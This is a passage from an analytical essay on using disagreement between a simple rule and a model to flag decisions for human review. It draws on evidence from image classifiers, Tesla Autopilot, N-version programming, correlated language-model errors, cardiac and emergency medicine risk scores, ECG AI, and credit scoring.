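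If an improved model makes only 100 errors, all on hard cases, the rule makes the same error on 50 of them. Disagreement then has a recall of 50% and a precision of 3.3%, compared with 85% and 5.4% if the rule and the model erred independently. The remaining errors may well be on hard cases, since errors on easy cases are usually the easiest to fix.

### Two image classifiers and a Tesla

In the image experiment in *Arguing Machines*, which used the ImageNet photograph collection, disagreement had a precision of 62.4% and a recall of 57.6%. The precision is much higher than in the worked example partly because the model was wrong on 25.2% of the pictures, so picking pictures at random would have had a precision of 25.2%. The trigger's precision was about 2.5 times that.

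Fridman and colleagues also scored the same flags by a more lenient standard, which counts the model as right if the correct label is among its five best guesses. The model's error rate fell to 8.0% and precision fell to 22.2%, while recall rose to 64.6%. Precision fell partly because the trigger compared only the top labels, and two networks can differ on those while both have the correct label in their top five. But a flagged case was 2.8 times as likely to be an error as a randomly drawn one, slightly more than under the stricter standard. As in the worked example, precision can fall by two-thirds without the trigger becoming worse at picking out errors.

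The researchers' figures suggest that the two networks mostly failed on the same pictures, although the researchers called it surprising that such similar networks "do not fail the same way". The checker was wrong on 29.0% of all pictures, but on about 80% of those that the model got wrong. The trigger still found more than half of the model's errors, largely because ImageNet has 1,000 possible labels, so two networks that are both wrong often choose different labels. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong networks would have to give the same answer, so with the same overlap the trigger would have found only about 20% of the errors. This difference matters when applying the result to loans or hospital admissions, where there are few possible answers.

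The driving test used a different kind of disagreement, between Tesla's Autopilot and a network trained to steer from video. Fridman and colleagues trained the network on 420 hours of recordings made while Autopilot was in control of 16 Teslas. They added up the difference between the two systems' steering angles over one second and flagged the moment if the total passed a threshold. To judge the flags, they used about 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took over or Autopilot handed back control. The method predicted whether a disengagement would come in the next five seconds with 90.4% accuracy.

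But that figure comes from a test set in which the researchers sampled evenly from the periods around disengagements and from ordinary driving, which is far more common on the road. They counted six seconds around each disengagement, so 6,500 disengagements make up about 11 of the 420 hours, or 2.6%. If the method misses 9.6% of the periods around disengagements and gives false warnings during 9.6% of ordinary driving, only about one in five of its warnings would come near a disengagement, and a driver would get between five and six minutes of false warnings an hour.

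A disengagement doesn't always mean that Autopilot made an error, either. The researchers treated every one as a situation that a person handled better, but a driver might also take over to leave the motorway. Because their network learned from Autopilot's steering, it was close to a copy of the model it was checking. A copy may still steer differently from the original in unfamiliar scenes, such as a complicated merge or worn lane markings. Disagreement with it is therefore a sign that the situation is unusual, and only indirectly a sign that the model is wrong.

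### Programs written by different people

Software engineers learned about shared errors well before machine learning became common. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two will almost never fail together.

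Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Six of the programs never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed on less than 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight programs failed together on two tests.

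One of the shared mistakes was in geometry. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in a more reliable one, and all 37 were on tests where it also made the first program fail. If the more reliable program were the model and the other its check, the check would have missed all 37 of the model's errors from this mistake and raised 194 false alarms because of it.

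Knight and Leveson had taken great care over the specification, and thought the programmers had misunderstood the geometry or the way computers round numbers. The specification wasn't to blame. People with different training, at different universities, found the same parts of the problem hard.

Programs written by AI coding agents can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to agents from several companies. They then tested the 48 programs, written in three programming languages, that passed an entry exam. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs had trouble checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them used the circle that passes through all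 three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. The researchers could compare failures in 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and in 81 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which any two good ones could outvote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain across 224 programming problems and twelve language models. Combining five programs by vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have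 allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes, and the evidence suggests that the best ones overlap most. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and more options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. Overlap was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models with nothing obvious in common.

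Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A correction like this is necessary because two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases, so a high agreement rate is very weak evidence that they share errors.

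Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, come closest to measuring the recall of a disagreement trigger. They gave 15 models the same true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took each model's verdict both from its answer and from a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors on false claims, depending on the kind of probe.

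They also give a formula that connects shared errors to the correlation between errors, which is often what researchers publish. In the notation of this section:

*c* = *mr* + ρ√(*m*(1 − *m*)*r*(1 − *r*))

Here ρ is the correlation, and *mr* is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. In the worked example, 300 shared errors correspond to a correlation of 0.29, and the 450 that made the trigger useless correspond to 0.48. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.28 for one kind of probe. A seemingly modest correlation can therefore cut recall from 85% to about 40%.

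Choosing a checker from a different company helped less than one might expect in their data. With the same kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share depends on how often each system is wrong as well as on the correlation.

A shared bias can also lead two judges to make the same mistakes. Many of the models said yes too readily. When the researchers used the models' answers unadjusted, two models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time. When they raised the threshold so that the models said yes only as often as the probes did, this fell to 13.3%. Similarly, if a lender's rule and model were both too lenient, they would agree on many bad loans even if they judged applicants in quite different ways.

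Adding more checkers also has limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected figure was only 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to 17 problems, and when all 67 models fail on the same problem, the answer key or the grading may be at fault. But if the failures are real, comparing the models' answers could not have produced the right one.

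All of these studies compare programs with programs, or language models with language models. A committee's checklist has a different origin from a neural network, so it should avoid some of the overlap in errors that comes from shared training, though not the overlap that comes from hard cases. An organisation has to measure how much overlap remains between its own rule and model.

### What agreement is worth

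If the rule and the model make errors independently, their agreement is quite reassuring. In the worked example, it cuts the chance that the model is wrong from 5% to 0.9%. If they share 300 errors, agreement cuts that chance only to 3.5%, and if they share 450, the chance rises slightly above 5%. An organisation can't tell which of these cases applies unless it knows how many errors its rule and model share.

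Even when a model repeatedly gives the same answer, that answer can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The figure on the same questions was 36% for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model that was less consistent but about as accurate. Asking again removes random errors, but a model will usually repeat a systematic error.

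Reviewers can't tell from the flagged cases how many errors the rule and the model share. Suppose they go through 1,400 flags and find that the model was wrong in 200 and the rule in 1,200. The model might have made only those 200 errors, or it might have made 500 and shared the other 300 with the rule. Recall, the share of the model's errors that get flagged, is 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. Finding out which is true requires checking cases where the rule and the model agree, which is one reason to run random audits.

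The more accurate the model, the more decisions people must check to estimate what share of its errors disagreement with the rule would catch. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures are extremely rare, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently. A good model creates a milder version of the same problem. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, 10,000 fully checked decisions will contain about ten errors. If the rule shares one of those errors and disagreement catches the other nine, the estimated recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

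## Evidence from medicine

Medicine is a good place to study disagreement between a rule and a model because the outcome usually shows which was right. Researchers can check whether a patient survived the following months, or whether an X-ray of the heart's arteries (an angiogram) showed a blockage. They can therefore count errors in the cases where the rule and the model agree, as well as in those flagged because they disagree.

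### How much better the complex models are

It was once doubtful whether complex models beat simple ones in medicine. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons of the two methods. Logistic regression is an older method that gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It did as well as machine learning on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias. Machine learning was ahead only in the 137 with a high risk.

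These comparisons measured *discrimination*, which is how well a system ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If the outcome is death, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

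Later studies with more data do find an advantage for machine learning, but often a small one. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,087 heart operations in the UK. It tested several methods on the same 18 facts that surgeons use for EuroSCORE II, a standard score for the risk of dying after such an operation. On the most recent operations, held back for testing, EuroSCORE II had an AUROC of 0.818. The best method, gradient boosting, which adds together many short decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.834. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models* (Issa, Trad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among 47,276 people who had surgery for a broken hip. Using facts known before the operation, logistic regression predicted deaths within 30 days with an AUROC of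 0.756, and machine learning reached 0.772.

The gap was far wider at an emergency department in Salford. *Performance of machine learning versus the national early warning score* (Watson, Boulitsakis Logothetis and colleagues, 2024) used 174,393 admissions to predict who would die or need critical care within 24 hours. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.66, while the best model, a language model that also read the triage notes, reached 0.98. But that model's inputs included the patient's main diagnosis, which may not be available when a patient arrives. Joshi and colleagues left diagnoses out of their Wigan model because coders usually assign them after the patient has gone home. A version of the Salford model that used only the triage notes and basic facts such as age still reached 0.91.

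Adding information seems to have helped more than using a more complex method. In Wigan, Joshi and colleagues first tried logistic regression, gradient boosting and another tree-based method, but dropped all three because they performed worse than NEWS2.

The likely meaning of a disagreement depends on whether the rule and the model use the same information. If the model reads notes that the rule ignores, the rule will be wrong in most disagreements. At its usual threshold, NEWS found only 12% of the Salford patients who deteriorated, so it could have caught few of the model's misses. If both use the same information, they are closer in accuracy but share more errors. Sinha and colleagues found that predictions were too high at some hospitals and too low at others, and that changing the method made little difference within a hospital. All the methods lacked some information about those hospitals,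 and comparing the methods would not have revealed this.

Poor calibration, a mismatch between predicted and observed risk, can also create disagreements. EuroSCORE II, for example, overestimated the risk of death at every level. Issa and colleagues summarise calibration with a slope and an intercept. The slope is 1 if differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and close to 0 if patients with high predictions die about as often as patients with low ones. The intercept should be 0, and is negative if predictions are too high overall and positive if they are too low. The simplest regression in their study had an almost perfect slope of 1.009 but an intercept of −0.336, so patients with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 7%.

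### Heart-pump patients on whom two models disagreed

Average accuracy doesn't show what happens to the patients on whom two systems disagree. Kilic, Dochtermann and colleagues (2021), in *Using machine learning to improve risk prediction*, looked at those patients separately. They used registry records of 16,120 people in the US and Canada who received a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that supports a failing heart. Of them, 13.3% died within 90 days and 23.1% within a year.

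The researchers fitted a logistic regression and a gradient-boosting model to three-quarters of the patients and tested both on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. Both used only information known before the operation. Gradient boosting was somewhat better overall, with an AUROC of 0.740 against logistic regression's 0.707 for deaths within 90 days, and 0.714 against 0.691 for deaths within a year.

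Next they divided the patients into three equal groups by the regression's predicted risk. For 90-day deaths, this put the boundaries at 7.6% and 14.0%. They applied the same boundaries to the gradient-boosting model and called a patient *discordant* if the two methods chose different bands. By this definition 33.4% of patients were discordant for 90-day deaths, and 28.2% for one-year deaths. Both methods ranked the discordant patients much less well:

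| AUROC | Same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, 90 days | 0.752 | 0.536 |
| Gradient boosting, 90 days | 0.772 | 0.623 |
| Regression, one year | 0.726 | 0.555 |
| Gradient boosting, one year | 0.742 | 0.613 |

For 90-day deaths, the regression was hardly better than a coin toss on discordant patients, and its calibration slope fell from 0.925 to 0.165.

The death rates show which method was the better guide. Each cell below gives the share of its patients who died within 90 days and its total number of patients. The two methods agreed on the patients in the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

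| | Regression: low | Regression: intermediate | Regression: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient boosting: low** (below 7.6%) | 3.4% of 844 | 4.2% of 189 | 0% of 10 |
| **Gradient boosting: intermediate** (7.6–14.0%) | 8.1% of 459 | 9.7% of 832 | 10.2% of 325 |
| **Gradient boosting: high** (above 14.0%) | 14.3% of 42 | 15.4% of 324 | 27.5% of 1,007 |

In all six cells where the regression and gradient boosting disagreed, the death rate was within the risk band that gradient boosting assigned. For example, the regression rated 325 patients as high risk and gradient boosting rated them as intermediate. Of these patients, 10.2% died, which is within the intermediate band.

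The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it sounds, because a few deaths could have changed it. The 14.3% in the bottom-left cell represents six deaths, and five would have put the rate in the intermediate band. In the cell of 459 patients, three fewer deaths would have put the rate in the low band. But pooling the discordant patients supports the same conclusion. Their death rates were 4.0%, 8.9% and 15.3% in gradient boosting's low, intermediate and high bands, compared with 8.6%, 11.3% and 9.9% in the regression's. The regression's rating was therefore almost useless once gradient boosting had contradicted it.

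The one-year results were less one-sided. Here the boundaries were 15.6% and 25.1%.

| | Regression: low | Regression: intermediate | Regression: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient boosting: low** | 9.5% of 961 | 12.7% of 221 | 5.6% of 18 |
| **Gradient boosting: intermediate** | 18.5% of 368 | 20.9% of 870 | 27.4% of 263 |
| **Gradient boosting: high** | 13.3% of 15 | 26.7% of 251 | 43.8% of 1,062 |

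Gradient boosting chose the right risk band in four of the six discordant cells, which together hold about three-quarters of the discordant patients. The regression was right in the other two, one of which has only 15 patients. The other has 263, whom the regression rated as high risk and gradient boosting as intermediate. Their death rate was slightly above the upper limit of the intermediate band.

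Kilic and colleagues found that both methods ranked discordant patients less accurately, which is a reason to have a person review these cases. The more complex method was usually still the better guide to them, so the reviewer has reason not to side with the simpler method by default.

However, part of the drop in AUROC comes from how the study formed its groups. When the methods agreed, they rated many patients low and many others high, and these two groups are easy to rank. Gradient boosting put 58% of the discordant patients in the intermediate band, compared with 31% of the rest, and any system will struggle to rank people whose risks are similar. Gradient boosting's calibration slope for discordant patients was nearly ideal, at 0.990, although it predicted about 18% more deaths than occurred. Its low AUROC on these patients therefore doesn't mean that its risk estimates were badly wrong.

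The discordant patients weren't the sickest either. About 10% of them died within 90 days, compared with 14% of those on whom the methods agreed and 27.5% of those whom both rated as high risk. Most disagreements were between neighbouring risk bands, and only 52 patients had a low rating from one method and a high rating from the other. A hospital that used disagreement to decide who needed the most care would choose the wrong patients, though it might still use it to decide whose prognosis needs a second opinion.

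Kilic and colleagues suggest more modest uses that don't require anyone to decide which method is right. Surgeons could give patients on whom the two methods disagree a range of risk instead of a single percentage, and officials who compare hospitals' death rates could give these patients less weight. The study didn't test whether a doctor who reviewed these patients would have predicted their outcomes any better.

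This kind of logistic regression is not a simple rule either. An algorithm chose its inputs from a large registry, it uses exact values instead of bands, and it was fitted to the same records as the model it was used to check. A points score on a chart would be cruder and would probably disagree with the model more often, but its mistakes might also be more independent of the model's.

### Rules that doctors use at the bedside

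Some bedside rules are too inaccurate to check a model. *Development and Performance of the Pulmonary Embolism Result Forecast Model (PERFORM)* (Banerjee, Sofela and colleagues, 2019) tested three rules that help doctors decide who needs a scan for a blood clot in the lungs. Among 201 outpatients at two US hospitals, the rules had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.60, while a neural network reached 0.81 at both hospitals. The comparison put the rules at a disadvantage because doctors had already chosen all these patients for a scan, perhaps based on the same signs the rules count, and an expert had to work out the scores afterwards from medical records.

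The evidence from heart attacks is better. When a coronary artery is blocked, doctors need to reopen it quickly, usually with a balloon threaded through a blood vessel. They decide who needs this at once largely from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. The standard rule, which a doctor can check with a ruler, uses the ST segment, a short stretch of the trace after the main spike of each heartbeat. The rule is positive if this segment is at least 1 mm too high in two neighbouring leads, though the cut-offs are higher in two of the chest leads, where they depend on age and sex.

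The rule misses many blocked arteries, and other conditions can also raise the ST segment. Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the Slovak company Powerful Medical, was trained on more than 18,000 ECGs to recognise a blocked artery whether or not the ST segment is raised. It returns a score from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 normally counted as positive.

Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared a simple rule with an AI model on 304 patients for whom a Houston hospital had called out its emergency heart team. Angiograms and blood tests showed that 186 had a blocked or nearly blocked artery.

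| | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 170 | 82 |
| **Model wrong** | 18 | 34 |

The rule and the model disagreed on 100 patients, and the model was right about 82 of them. Cooper and colleagues conclude that when the two disagree, the model is more than four times as likely as the rule to be right. For a disagreement trigger, it matters more whether the model is wrong more often about the flagged patients than about the others. The model was wrong about 18% of the patients on whom the two disagreed and 17% of those on whom they agreed. Reviewers who picked 100 patients at random would have expected to find 17 of the model's errors, compared with 18 among the 100 flagged patients.

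The rule was right about 62% of patients overall, but it was no better than chance at catching the model's errors, because it was also wrong about 34 of the 52 patients the model got wrong. The result may not apply to a wider group of patients, because doctors had already judged all 304 to be emergencies, and some had recently had a cardiac arrest, which distorts the ECG for any reader.

### What happened in each direction

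Swedish data cover a much wider group. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, ran the rule and Queen of Hearts on the ECGs of 24,511 people who came to five emergency departments with chest pain. Only 467 of them (1.9%) had a blocked artery. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened to each group:

| | Patients | Had a blocked artery |
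|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 149 | 100 (67%) |
| Model positive, rule negative | 331 | 143 (43%) |
| Model negative, rule positive | 462 | 7 (1.5%) |
| Both negative | 23,569 | 217 (0.9%) |

Disagreement would have flagged 793 patients, about 3% of the total. The model was wrong about 195 of them, a precision of 25%, 13 times that of a random draw. The flags caught 42% of the model's errors (recall). These are good figures, but nearly all the errors caught came from one direction of disagreement. The model had raised a false alarm in 188 of the 195 cases and missed a blocked artery in only seven.

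When the model was positive and the rule negative, 43% of the patients had a blocked artery. These 143 cases count as false alarms, but the flags could be valuable, as with the Wigan patient, because hospitals rely on the rule. The model identified 243 people with a blocked artery, only 21 of whom had an angiogram within 90 minutes.

The share can be higher when doctors already suspect a heart problem. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction* (2026), Nani, Donazzan and colleagues followed 1,490 patients at a hospital in Bolzano, Italy, who had suspicious symptoms but no ST elevation. An AI reading was positive for 108 of them, and 91 of those (84%) had a blocked artery. The share was higher than in Sweden partly because blocked arteries were about five times as common among the Bolzano patients as among the Swedish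 patients without ST elevation. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) reports similar evidence from 1,032 emergency call-outs in the US. Queen of Hearts detected 553 of 601 confirmed heart attacks from the first ECG and standard triage detected 427, so the model caught at least 126 that triage missed.

Disagreement in the other direction, where the model is negative and the rule is positive, matters more for safety, because a patient could die if the model wrongly rules out a blocked artery. In Sweden, only 1.5% of patients with this kind of disagreement had a blocked artery, compared with 1.9% of all patients with chest pain. Reviewers would have had to examine 66 such patients for each blocked artery they found. They would still not have examined 217 of the 224 patients whose blocked arteries the model missed, because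 the rule was negative for those patients too.

In these patients, the model's own uncertainty was a much better guide to the blocked arteries it missed than the rule was. If Lindow and colleagues had lowered the model's cut-off for a positive score from 0.5 to 0.1, it would have picked out another 389 patients, 41 of whom had a blocked artery. The rule picked out 462 patients, seven of whom had one.

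The Swedish sample puts the rule at a disadvantage. Ambulance crews take patients with obvious ST elevation straight to a heart unit, so the cases the rule catches most easily never reached these emergency departments. The model would probably have recognised most of those cases too. Another disadvantage for the rule is that software measured the ST segments, and it tends to read them lower than a person would. Three of the researchers own shares in Powerful Medical, but the company ran its model without knowing which patients had a blocked artery.

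A disagreement in the same direction had a very different outcome when a doctor was on the other side. Sharkey, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, studied 2,523 patients at three US heart centres. In each case medical staff, usually an emergency doctor or ambulance crew, had seen a worrying ECG and called for an immediate angiogram. Queen of Hearts was negative for 355 of them:

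| What doctors found | Patients |
|---|---|
| A narrowed or blocked artery that had caused a heart attack | 128 (36%) |
| A heart attack without such an artery | 121 (34%) |
| No heart attack | 106 (30%) |

Of the 128 patients in the first row, 109 had an emergency procedure to reopen or bypass the artery. A hospital that let the model cancel call-outs would have delayed treatment for many of them. Some of the 121 patients in the second row were also seriously ill, though they had no artery to reopen.

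The same negative result from the model thus left a 1.5% chance of a blocked artery in the Swedish study and a 36% chance of a responsible artery in the US study. The studies defined their outcomes slightly differently, but the percentages differ mainly because the patients did. In Sweden, the rule applied a measurement to everyone with chest pain. In the US, staff also considered the patient's symptoms, which neither the rule nor the model uses, and 82% of all the patients they sent had a responsible artery. When a cardiologist later reread the ECGs of the 128 patients the model had missed, 47 had no pattern that would normally justify an emergency call-out. A simple rule applied to the ECG would have missed many of those 47 as well.

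A doctor's decision to call the emergency team seems to be a better check on a negative reading than the ST-elevation rule alone. A reviewer may also need evidence beyond the original ECG. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a study from Busan, South Korea, doctors reading ECGs without help recognised 68.3% of heart attacks with ST elevation, while an AI system recognised 96.7%, although the doctors raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer who only rereads the same ECG may therefore overrule a correct model. A second ECG a few minutes later, an ultrasound of the heart or a blood test would provide evidence that neither the rule nor the model used.

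### Trials so far

All the comparisons between Queen of Hearts and the rule described above used stored ECGs. They can show which reading was right, but not whether a review would have changed a patient's treatment. A few trials have begun to test AI readings in practice.

The largest trial, in Taiwan, randomised 43,234 patients, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. An AI system alerted doctors to heart attacks with ST elevation. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery was 82 minutes with the alerts and 96 without. That comparison included only 77 patients in one group and 68 in the other, according to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, and the analysis did not keep every patient in their randomly assigned group. The system was also designed to detect the same kind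 of heart attack as the rule, so the trial mainly tested whether an alert makes doctors act faster.

The Turkish trial DIFOCCULT-3 is closer to a test of disagreement. Some teams of cardiologists followed the usual ST-elevation approach, and others actively searched for blocked arteries using their own judgement, AI readings and ultrasound. *The new occlusive/non-occlusive MI paradigm* (Aslanger and Aggul, 2026) reports results for the 4,089 patients without clear ST elevation. The active search identified 63.7% of the blocked arteries in its group, while the guidelines' extra criteria for high-risk patients identified 7.1% in the other group. The search also wrongly picked out about 20% of patients who had no blocked artery, compared with about 4% for the guideline criteria. Because the doctors combined several methods, the result can't show how much the AI contributed.

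Finding more blocked arteries should help patients, but this is still unproven. According to *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, the key unanswered question is whether earlier recognition improves outcomes. *A Diagnostic Paradigm Shift in Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that the main outcome of DIFOCCULT-3 is death or readmission to hospital within a year.

A trial in Lugano, Switzerland, comes closest to testing what happens when the rule is negative and the model positive. It aims to enroll 500 patients with suspected heart attacks but no clear diagnosis of ST elevation, according to the registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2025). The trial randomizes whether their doctors see a reading from Powerful Medical's AI. Since doctors have found no clear ST elevation in these patients, every positive AI reading is a disagreement. The trial will measure deaths, time to treatment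 and the amount of heart damage, and should finish in 2027. It excludes patients with clear ST elevation, so it can't show what happens when the rule is positive and the model negative.

None of these trials uses disagreement itself to trigger a review. A trial of this trigger would run the rule and the model on every patient and randomly assign those on whom they disagreed to an extra review or ordinary care. To show that the rule is useful, the trial would also need a group in which reviewers saw the same number of patients chosen another way, such as by the model's score. It would have to follow patients whom both systems classified as negative, because in Sweden that group contained almost all the blocked arteries that the model missed.

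## Evidence from lending

Lenders often compare two scoring models applicant by applicant, usually before replacing one with the other. A disagreement trigger would flag the applicants on whom the two models differ. But a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so the comparison lacks repayment outcomes for rejected applicants, a gap that most of the medical studies did not have.

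### Scorecards and swap sets

Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three facts:

- **Length of credit history:** 10 points for under 3 years, 25 for 3 to 10 years, 40 for more than 10.
- **Missed payments in the past two years:** 40 points for none, 15 for one, 0 for more.
- **Share of credit card limits in use:** 30 points for under 30%, 20 for 30–80%, 10 for more than 80%.

The lender approves anyone with at least 85 points. It then builds a new model that gives less weight to the length of the history and more to the debt. Four invented applicants might fare like this:

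| Applicant | History | Missed payments | Limits in use | Points | Scorecard | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 0 | 25% | 80 | refuse | approve |
| B | 15 years | 0 | 90% | 90 | approve | refuse |
| C | 15 years | 0 | 20% | 110 | approve | approve |
| D | 2 years | 2 | 90% | 20 | refuse | refuse |

The credit bureau Experian would call A a *swap-in*, because only the new model would approve A, and B a *swap-out*, because only the old one would approve B. Swap-ins and swap-outs together make up the swap set. Experian's *Use of Swap Sets to Measure Impact of Model Changes* (2018) explains that a lender can use this exchange of applicants to reduce its share of bad loans while approving as many people as before, or to approve more people with the same share of bad loans. In Experian's example, the new model cuts the share of bad loans from 8.3% to 4.9%.

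A lender usually does this analysis when it changes models, and then retires the old scorecard. A disagreement trigger would keep the scorecard running and send every applicant like A and B to an underwriter for as long as the new model was in use.

### The borrowers Upstart accepted

The best-known study of a swap set in consumer lending is *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022), which examines Upstart, a US online platform for personal loans. Upstart's model uses credit reports and facts that lenders traditionally ignore, such as education and employment. The study compares Upstart's decisions with those of a "traditional model" that uses only credit reports, income and the loan amount. The data cover about 770,000 loans from 2014 to early 2021 and 2.4 million applications that Upstart turned down.

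In the February 2022 draft of *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio and colleagues reported that the traditional model would have refused about 60% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 whom Upstart funded. In a December draft, they put the figure at 70%. The abstract of the published version gives a different ratio, the share of low-score applicants rejected by traditional models whom Upstart approves, which is 15–30%. The figures are compatible because Upstart turned down most of the people the traditional model would have refused, but the ones it accepted still made up most of its low-score borrowers.

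If Upstart had used the traditional model as a check, it would therefore have flagged most of its loans to people with scores below 640 and very few to people above 740, whom the two models approved at similar rates.

The traditional model, however, is a logistic regression with more than 1,400 variables, not a simple rule. Upstart developed it in coordination with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The December draft also includes a grid that is much closer to a simple rule, which a large bank uses to decide on loans from just the credit score and the ratio of debt to income. The grid would have refused every Upstart borrower with a score below 660. Such borrowers received 58% of the loans in the researchers' main analysis of repayment. A trigger based on the grid would have sent all of them to a person, so it would have done little to narrow down which cases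 to review.

Upstart's returns suggest that these loans were not mistakes. Among loans from 2018, those to borrowers with scores below 660 earned about 0.4 percentage points a year more than the rest. The advantage was 1.8 points for loans from 2019 and 2.6 for those from early 2020. These returns don't show that few of the borrowers defaulted, because loans can also earn good returns through high interest rates, and the average rate at Upstart was 22%. The calculation also treated the balance on unfinished loans as fully repaid, which overstates the return on any that later defaulted.

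Upstart supplied the data and employs Carmichael. According to the December draft, the agreement with Upstart protected the researchers' independence. Few outsiders could have done the study, because lenders rarely release their models' decisions on applicants they reject.

### More data or a better algorithm?

Upstart's model differs from the traditional one in both its data and its algorithm. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it has the extra facts about education and work. To separate the two effects, Di Maggio and colleagues added the extra facts to the traditional model without changing its basic method. They used the AUROC to compare how well each version ranked borrowers by risk:

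| Prediction based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Credit score alone | 0.54 |
| Credit score, income, debts and a few other facts | 0.58 |
| Traditional model | 0.60 |
| Traditional model with the extra facts | 0.64 |
| Upstart's model | 0.66 |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 0.60 to 0.66 came from the extra data and one-third from the algorithm. Changing the algorithm first might have given a different split, since a random forest might also get more out of the credit reports. The published abstract likewise attributes the gains for people with short credit files mainly to data, and reports that the algorithm helps more where credit reports contain more information.

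The reason the rule and the model disagree affects what a reviewer can do with a flag. If the model approved someone because of a degree and a salaried job, which the rule ignores, the reviewer can check both. If the rule and the model used the same credit report but weighed it differently, there may be no particular fact to check.

### A credit score and a model with the same information

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, compared a widely used US credit score with a machine-learning model that uses nearly the same information. Both try to predict whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The model combines a neural network with gradient boosting and uses 79 facts from credit reports. It uses only information the law allows in a credit score, which excludes age and location. The researchers trained it on one quarter's data and tested it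 on people's files two years later, repeating this for 2006 to 2016 to produce 26 million predictions.

The model had an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.856 for the score. The algorithm may not account for the whole difference. The company behind the score doesn't publish its exact inputs or the age of its training data, and a score fitted to older records would do worse for that reason alone. The company may also accept some loss of accuracy to keep the score easy to explain, for example by ensuring that a missed payment can never raise it.

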